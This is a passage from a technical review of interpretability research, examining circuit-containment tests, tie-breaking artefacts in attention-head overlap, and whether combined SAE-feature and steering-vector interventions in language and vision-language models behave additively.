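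None of these models learned a general way to combine proof rules. After the curriculum and reinforcement learning, models trained on the original, less varied examples reached 95.8% accuracy on familiar kinds of proof but 0.4% on more deeply nested ones. They did almost as badly when the format changed. Their circuits explain how they handle combinations they have practised, and these circuits might include the kind of combination-specific weights that Csordás and colleagues found.

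### How ties can create overlap

Even a simple count of shared attention heads can be an artefact. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with a sparse one by listing the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit. The lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.666, which looks like strong evidence that the two models use the same heads.

However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke these ties in numerical order. If 100 heads tie for all ten places, this rule picks the same ten in both models and gives an overlap of 1. Two random sets of ten would typically share one head, an overlap of 1/19, or about 0.05. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

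Ranking heads by the measured effect of ablating each one gave an overlap of only 0.006, roughly what chance would produce with 1,024 heads. This low overlap is not surprising, because separately trained models have no obvious reason to use heads with the same numbers. But ties in the ranking could also distort a containment test within one model. If the compound circuit and a simple circuit both fill their last places from the same list of tied nodes, the compound circuit will seem to contain more of the simple one than it does.

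### What connecting nodes might do

It is unclear what the bridge nodes in these proof models compute. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) gives a detailed example of how attention heads can combine parts. The researchers trained a small transformer on prompts that define colours for symbols and show what a function does. For example, a prompt might define A as red, B as blue, C as green and D as pink, and give "C S D = pink green". S therefore swaps the two colours, so the answer to "B S A" is "red blue". The model answered 98% of such questions correctly with new combinations of definitions.

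Its circuit works by passing positions between tokens. One head marks every A in the prompt with A's position in the question (third), and another passes this mark on to "red". Other heads mark "pink" in the function's example as the colour of the third token there, D. To produce its first word, the model takes the mark "third" from "pink", the first colour in the example's result. The output head then finds "red", whose mark from the question is also "third". For the second word, the model does the same with "green", C and the first position, and finds "blue".

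The same heads work for any function or colour the prompt defines. The networks of Csordás and colleagues failed to learn this kind of routing. A circuit for looking up one colour would not need the heads that follow the function's example, so those heads would count as bridge nodes. But Tang and colleagues did not search for separate circuits for the parts, and the model had trained specifically on combining definitions.

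### What this means for the containment test

A compound circuit can contain the circuits for its parts and still have bridge nodes, because the compound task may need routing that its parts do not. A low bridge fraction does not establish containment, because it only measures how much of the compound circuit comes from the simple circuits. Suppose the AND and OR circuits have 1,000 nodes each and share none, and the compound circuit has 100 nodes, 95 from these two circuits and 5 bridge nodes. The bridge fraction is only 0.05, but the compound circuit leaves out 1,905 of the 2,000 nodes in the AND and OR circuits. A containment test must also measure what share of each simple circuit appears in the compound one.

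Both shares also need a baseline from repeated searches for the same circuit. If 30% of the nodes found by a second search for the AND circuit are missing from the first, a bridge fraction of 0.3 for AND-OR is not evidence that the compound task uses new components. Ablation can then separate the nodes the compound task needs from those the search failed to remove.

With sparse features, researchers could also see what the extra nodes represent. In the graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features that promote "Austin" combine a state with a request for its capital. These features could well be missing from both a circuit for finding a city's state and a circuit for naming capitals in general. If so, they would count as bridge nodes, and researchers could tell from their inputs that they join the two steps.

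## What happens when several feature sets are changed at once?

SHIFT removed 55 features from a classifier at once and got roughly the intended result. A joint-intervention test is stricter because the effects of separate changes must predict the effect of making them together, which requires that neither change alters the model's sensitivity to the other. Published results on this test are mixed. In a language model, combined changes had the predicted result about 90% of the time on one task, but in a vision model, a combined change lowered accuracy.

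### Building modules from features that are active together

The favourable result comes from Deng and colleagues, who grouped the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B into modules. They started from single prompts, such as three example sentences about other capitals followed by "The capital city of China is". They kept the five most active features at each token in every layer, and linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. For example, two such features that are active only on "China" would be linked. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, because these tend to be too general to interpret, and treated each remaining group of linked features as a module.

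A prompt about a country produced around 70 modules, but only two or three had a large effect on the output when ablated. For China, these modules represented either the country or the requested fact. To replace China with Nigeria, the researchers set the China features to zero and raised each Nigeria feature by a fixed share of its highest recorded activation. They used the same method to replace one kind of fact with another.

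The table shows the most likely next words after three such changes to a question about China's capital.

| Change | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| Nigeria for China | Abuja (87%) |
| Language for capital | Mandarin (35%), Chinese (28%), English (20%) |
| Both | English (75%), Yoruba (4%), Igbo (4%) |

After the combined change, the top answers included Yoruba and Igbo, which are Nigerian languages. This suggests that the model was answering about Nigeria. The predicted answer, "English", is weaker evidence because it would also be a likely guess if the model had lost the information about the country.

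### How often combined changes worked

Deng and colleagues tested three facts about each of ten countries, the translation of 11 words into three languages, and five ways of changing eight verbs, such as forming the past tense. In the table, "concept" means the country, word or verb, and "relation" means what is being asked about it. The last column is the product of the two separate success rates, a rough estimate of how often both changes would succeed together if they failed independently.

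| Task | Concept changed (%) | Relation changed (%) | Both changed (%) | Product of separate rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 | 89 |
| Translation | 75 | 98 | 64 | 74 |
| Verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 | 11 |

Combining the changes caused almost no extra failures for countries and some for translation. The verb result depends almost entirely on one relation. Combined changes succeeded 79% of the time when the new question was about a verb's first letter, but only 4.5% of the time on average for the other four relations.

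An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), covered only countries. Its success rates were 96% for changing the country, 92% for changing the fact and 90% for changing both. The final version added the harder tasks and replaced "composable" with "causal" in the title. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%.

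These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers tried many strengths for each change, reported the best, and then adjusted the strengths again for the combined changes. When they kept the strengths that worked best separately, combined changes succeeded 85% of the time for countries and 59% for translation. These numbers are fairer for a joint-intervention test, which should predict the combined result from separate ones. Strength matters a great deal, since raising the new country's features by 10% of their maximum gave the 96% success rate, but raising them by 25% gave only 22%.

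The scoring was also lenient, because an answer of up to five tokens counted as correct if it contained the right word. When the researchers changed a question about China's language into one about Nigeria's capital, the most likely next word was "Lagos", Nigeria's largest city, rather than "Abuja", its capital. The full answer named both cities, so it counted as a success.

### Why these modules were likely to combine

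Deng and colleagues selected modules in a way that favoured those that can be changed separately. They defined the China module as the features that recurred in the modules for China's capital, currency and language, and the capital module as the features that recurred across countries. This removes any feature specific to one combination, such as the capital of China. For country facts, they also ablated the influential modules and chose those that produced the most compositional changes in the output.

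Two modules from the same prompt cannot share features, because the method would have joined them into one. Country and fact modules also tend to lie at different depths. Eight of the ten country modules began in the first layer, while the fact modules were mostly in the second half of the model. Changing a country module and a fact module together therefore rarely changes the same activations in two ways.

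In the verb task, keeping only recurring features worked less well, so the researchers used modules specific to each combination of verb and relation. Without this selection, the modules' effects were less separate. Ablating the verb modules lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%, whereas ablating country modules left accuracy on verbs at 100%. However, changing the relation alone already failed for most verb questions, so the poor combined result does not necessarily come from an interaction.

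Modules can also leave out relevant information. When the researchers replaced the "fish" module with the "here" module in requests for Spanish and German translations, the model answered with words for "sea". They suggest that other knowledge about water stayed active after the fish module was removed, and that it combined with the idea of a place. Both modules may match their labels, but the result also depends on what remains active from the original prompt.

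Still, selection alone doesn't explain the success on countries, because the researchers tested the modules on questions worded differently from the prompts they used to find them. Combined changes worked 90% of the time with whole modules, but only 75% of the time with just the most influential feature for each country and fact. The method did not carry over well to transcoders, where changing the target language of a translation worked only 27% of the time.

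### Two feature sets in a model that reads images

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports the opposite result for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images. Zhou generated simple pictures of coloured shapes with seven types of question, such as how many red circles there are or which colour completes a pattern. A probe classified the question types most accurately at layer 21 (99.4%), so Zhou trained an SAE with 32,768 features at that layer.

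To find features for one type of task, Zhou gave each feature i the score

σᵢ = (average activation on the task − average activation on other examples) / √((v₁ + v₂) / 2)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the activation on the two groups of examples. A feature needed a score of at least 1.5 in the main experiments. The "pattern" set contains features that distinguish pattern questions from other questions. The "global" set contains features that distinguish complex reasoning from plain descriptions of images. The union contains both sets.

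The intervention rescales the chosen features at the image tokens:

h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1) zⱼ fⱼ, summed over the features j in the set

Here h is the original activation, zⱼ is the activation of feature j and fⱼ is its direction. A scale λ of 2 doubles the feature activations, 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 halves them and 0 sets them to zero.

On test questions, the pattern set with a scale of 2.0 raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points, while the union with a scale of 0.5 lowered it by 1.71 points. Zhou then applied the same features to four existing datasets. The table gives the results for 1,500 questions from each source.

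| Questions | Accuracy before (%) | Pattern set, scale 2.0 (points) | Union, scale 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's own pictures | 70.6 | +0.22 | −2.33 |
| NLVR2 (statements about pairs of photographs) | 89.5 | +2.54 | −6.29 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 82.8 | +1.37 | −4.53 |
| SNLI-VE (whether an image supports a sentence) | 40.7 | −0.33 | −3.18 |
| CLEVR (rendered objects) | 53.2 | +1.53 | −2.68 |

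Zhou concludes that useful feature sets interfere when combined. The losses are consistent, since the union of the sets also lowered accuracy in three other models. The gains are less certain. On Zhou's own pictures, a gain of 0.22 points is about three more correct answers out of 1,500, although the intervention changed about 157 answers. In one of the other models, the pattern set alone lowered accuracy.

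### Does the union fail because the sets interfere?

The comparison changes the direction of scaling as well as the choice of features. By the formula, a scale of 2.0 amplifies the pattern set, while a scale of 0.5 weakens the union. If strengthening the pattern features helps, weakening them could well do harm, whether or not the global features change too. Removing the pattern set entirely changed 57% of the model's answers, so the model depends on these features. A fair test would use scales that are all above 1 or all below 1.

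Zhou also gives no result for changing the global set alone, so readers cannot calculate the expected combined effect. If changing that set alone caused a loss of 2.08 points, the pattern set's gain of 0.37 would reduce the loss to 1.71. This is exactly the union's loss, so the effects would be additive.

The choice of scales makes this gap more serious. Zhou scaled the union by 0.5 so that its change would be as large as the change to the pattern set. Doubling the pattern set adds its whole vector, while halving the union subtracts half of the union's vector, so the union's vector must be about twice as long as the pattern set's. This matches the ratio in Zhou's appendix. Zhou also reports a cosine similarity of −0.33 between the average pattern and global vectors. If the sets share no features, the global vector must be about 2.1 times as long as the pattern vector. The union's vector then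 has a cosine similarity of about 0.88 with the global vector and only 0.15 with the pattern vector, so the combined change may be mostly a change to the global set.

It is also unclear whether the software followed the formula. In tests at layer 10, a scale of 1.0 should have had no effect, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points and changed a third of the answers. The software may have replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction, in which case the drop in accuracy would include the effect of everything the SAE fails to rebuild. Zhou trained the SAE on layer 21 and says that all interventions reuse it, so the reconstruction at layer 10 could be very poor. Reconstruction errors could also explain some of the changed answers at layer 21.

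Zhou interprets the layer 10 results differently. Accuracy fell by 25.5 points at a scale of 0.2 but only 4.7 points at 2.0, and Zhou concludes that weak interventions act as noise while strong ones overcome it. But by the formula, a scale of 0.2 removes 80% of each feature's activation, which is a larger change than multiplying the feature by 1.5, so it is not a weak intervention.

A control with shuffled feature sets gives further reason for doubt, because the shuffled union changed 14.73% of answers, the same share as the real union. Zhou describes this control in two ways. If the shuffled set contains random features, then they change as many answers as the chosen ones do. If the shuffling only moves features around within the union, the set stays the same and the control is uninformative. The shuffled union lowered accuracy by 0.67 points, compared with 1.67 for the real one, but in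 a larger sample of 1,000 questions the real union lowered accuracy by only 0.62 points.

Zhou's geometric explanation is that the two sets point in opposing directions, so their vectors cancel and leave mostly noise. A cosine similarity of −0.33 is far too weak for this. For vectors a and b,

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 × (−0.33) × |a| |b|

If both vectors have length 1, their sum has length √1.34, or about 1.16, which is longer than either. In the worst case, where one vector is a third as long as the other, the sum is still 94% as long as the longer one. Zhou's own estimate that the union's vector is about twice as long as a single set's also contradicts the idea of a collapse.

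Even complete cancellation between the two changes would not explain the damage, because the activation would be unchanged and the model would answer normally. The experiments show that this particular intervention on the union is harmful, but not that combining the sets causes the harm.

### Amplifying neurons for one task and testing another

Interference can also appear when researchers change the units for one task and measure another. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 that are more active on one kind of text, such as arithmetic, than on neutral sentences. They then multiplied those neurons' activations without changing the model's weights.

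In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, amplifying neurons in layer 8 improved arithmetic most, and amplifying neurons in layer 21 improved poetry most. Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons by 2.5 lowered a measure of poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points, but amplifying the poetry neurons had no meaningful effect on arithmetic.

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the order of the layers. A change in layer 8 affects everything computed later, including the poetry neurons in layer 21, while a change in layer 21 cannot affect layer 8. This explanation is plausible for the neurons themselves, but the result of the arithmetic still has to pass through layer 21 before it reaches the output, so a change there could disrupt it.

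The asymmetry may also come from how the researchers measured it. GPT-2 Medium initially gave correct arithmetic answers a probability of only 0.3% to 2.6%, so arithmetic had almost no room to get worse. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that the layer 8 intervention has almost no effect on poetry, which seems to contradict the drop they reported. They also never amplified the neurons for two tasks together, so their result points to possible side effects but doesn't test whether two effects add up.

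### Testing thousands of combinations

A more direct test of additivity comes from *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token. They ran the model with 384 random combinations of these features, removing the others and leaving the rest of the activation alone. They then fitted an additive model, which gives each feature one fixed effect, to 256 of the combinations and tested it on the other 128. Their main measure is

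residual = (variation the additive model fails to explain) / (total variation in the metric)

A residual of 0 means the effects are perfectly additive. Even a pure AND gate, where the metric is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise, has a residual of only 0.33, because the best additive model explains the other two thirds of the variation across the four possible combinations.

The tests covered six behaviours in three language models. Many residuals were small, with a median of 0.022 for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. That residual rose to 0.120 when the researchers replaced the SAE features with rotated directions that cover the same region of activation space. SAE features had lower residuals than rotated directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The dictionary directions therefore seem to have effects that are closer to additive, in addition to being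 interpretable.

Adding an interaction term for each pair of features to the additive model improved the predicted ranking of combinations in all 18 cases. The average rank correlation with the actual results was already high at 0.978 and rose to 0.996.

Even when the residual is low, the effects of ablating features separately may not predict the effect of ablating them together. The additive model averages each feature's effect over many combinations. In the AND example, this average is 0.5 for each feature, but ablating either one in the intact model lowers the metric by 1, as much as ablating both.

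The effects of steering were much less additive than those of removal. Steering adds feature directions to push the model towards some behaviour, whether or not those features are active on the prompt. The researchers used 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effects of 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left a residual of 0.64. Adding pairwise interactions reduced it to 0.39 and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Part of the remaining residual is probably fitting error, because the pairwise model has to estimate 137 numbers from 512 combinations.

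The size of a change may explain some of the difference. In the removal experiments, removing only half of each feature's contribution made the effects more additive in eight of nine cases. The second-order expansion predicts this, because halving both changes roughly halves their separate effects but quarters their interaction.

### Adding several steering directions

Features can also substitute for one another, in which case changing them one at a time understates their joint effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three features that each promote a different kind of content. When the researchers suppressed one, the model used content from the other two. When they suppressed all three, it produced grammatical sentence frames filled with placeholders. The three features behave much like the inputs of an OR gate.

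The directions of these three features had low cosine similarities (−0.02, 0.11 and 0.24). Amplifying them together also damaged the text, but much of the damage may come from the size of the change. Amplifying all three with a coefficient of 500 cut the variety of the output to 35% of normal, while amplifying a single feature with a coefficient of 1,000 cut it to 39%. The reported similarities imply that the vectors in these two interventions have almost the same length.

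Much of the other evidence comes from dense steering vectors. Researchers calculate these as the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, rather than taking them from a dictionary as they do SAE features. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combined vectors for attributes such as answer language and length in four models. Adding each vector at the layer where it worked best could produce both effects at once, and this worked well when the vectors were nearly at right angles. In later layers, the language and conciseness vectors became more similar and combining them became less reliable.

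Combining more vectors seems to be harder. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested up to four writing preferences at once, such as a formal tone together with alliteration. The more vectors they added, the less each preference showed in the text. Two of their four methods for combining vectors take an average, which weakens each vector as the number grows, so some decline is automatic. But the preferences also faded when they added vectors at different layers, or first made them orthogonal by removing their overlap. Zhou proposes a similar orthogonal projection as a remedy for the failed union but does not test it.

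### Which differences could explain the split?

Images are probably not the main reason one combination worked and the other failed, because text-only verb changes in Gemma 2 2B and text-only steering in Llama 3.1 8B also gave poor results. Image features might still be harder to separate, but no study has made the same kind of combined change to text and image features in one model.

A more plausible explanation is how the feature sets relate to each other. The country and fact modules share few or no features and mostly lie at different depths. Zhou changed both sets at one layer and found that they were almost always active together, but did not report how many features they share. Any overlap would distort the prediction, because adding the separate effects counts the shared features twice.

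Replacing features also differs from rescaling them. Deng and colleagues removed China when they added Nigeria, and removed one kind of fact when they added another. This left the model in a state similar to the one an ordinary question about Nigeria's language would produce. Doubling or halving a whole set of features may create a state that no ordinary prompt produces. The small residuals for removal and the large ones for steering fit this explanation, although the two experiments also used different features and tasks.

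The studies also measured success differently. In the country experiment, the predicted result was one particular answer, such as "English". Higher accuracy is a much vaguer prediction, because amplifying a feature that is more active on a task need not improve the answers. The effects of two sets could add up perfectly and still lower accuracy if one of the sets is harmful alone.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could double Gemma 2 2B's China and capital modules instead of replacing them, first separately and then together, and repeat the test with modules that share some features. If doubling fails even for modules without shared features, the kind of change matters more than the overlap. Doubling random feature sets of the same size would show how much of any failure comes from disturbing the model in any way.
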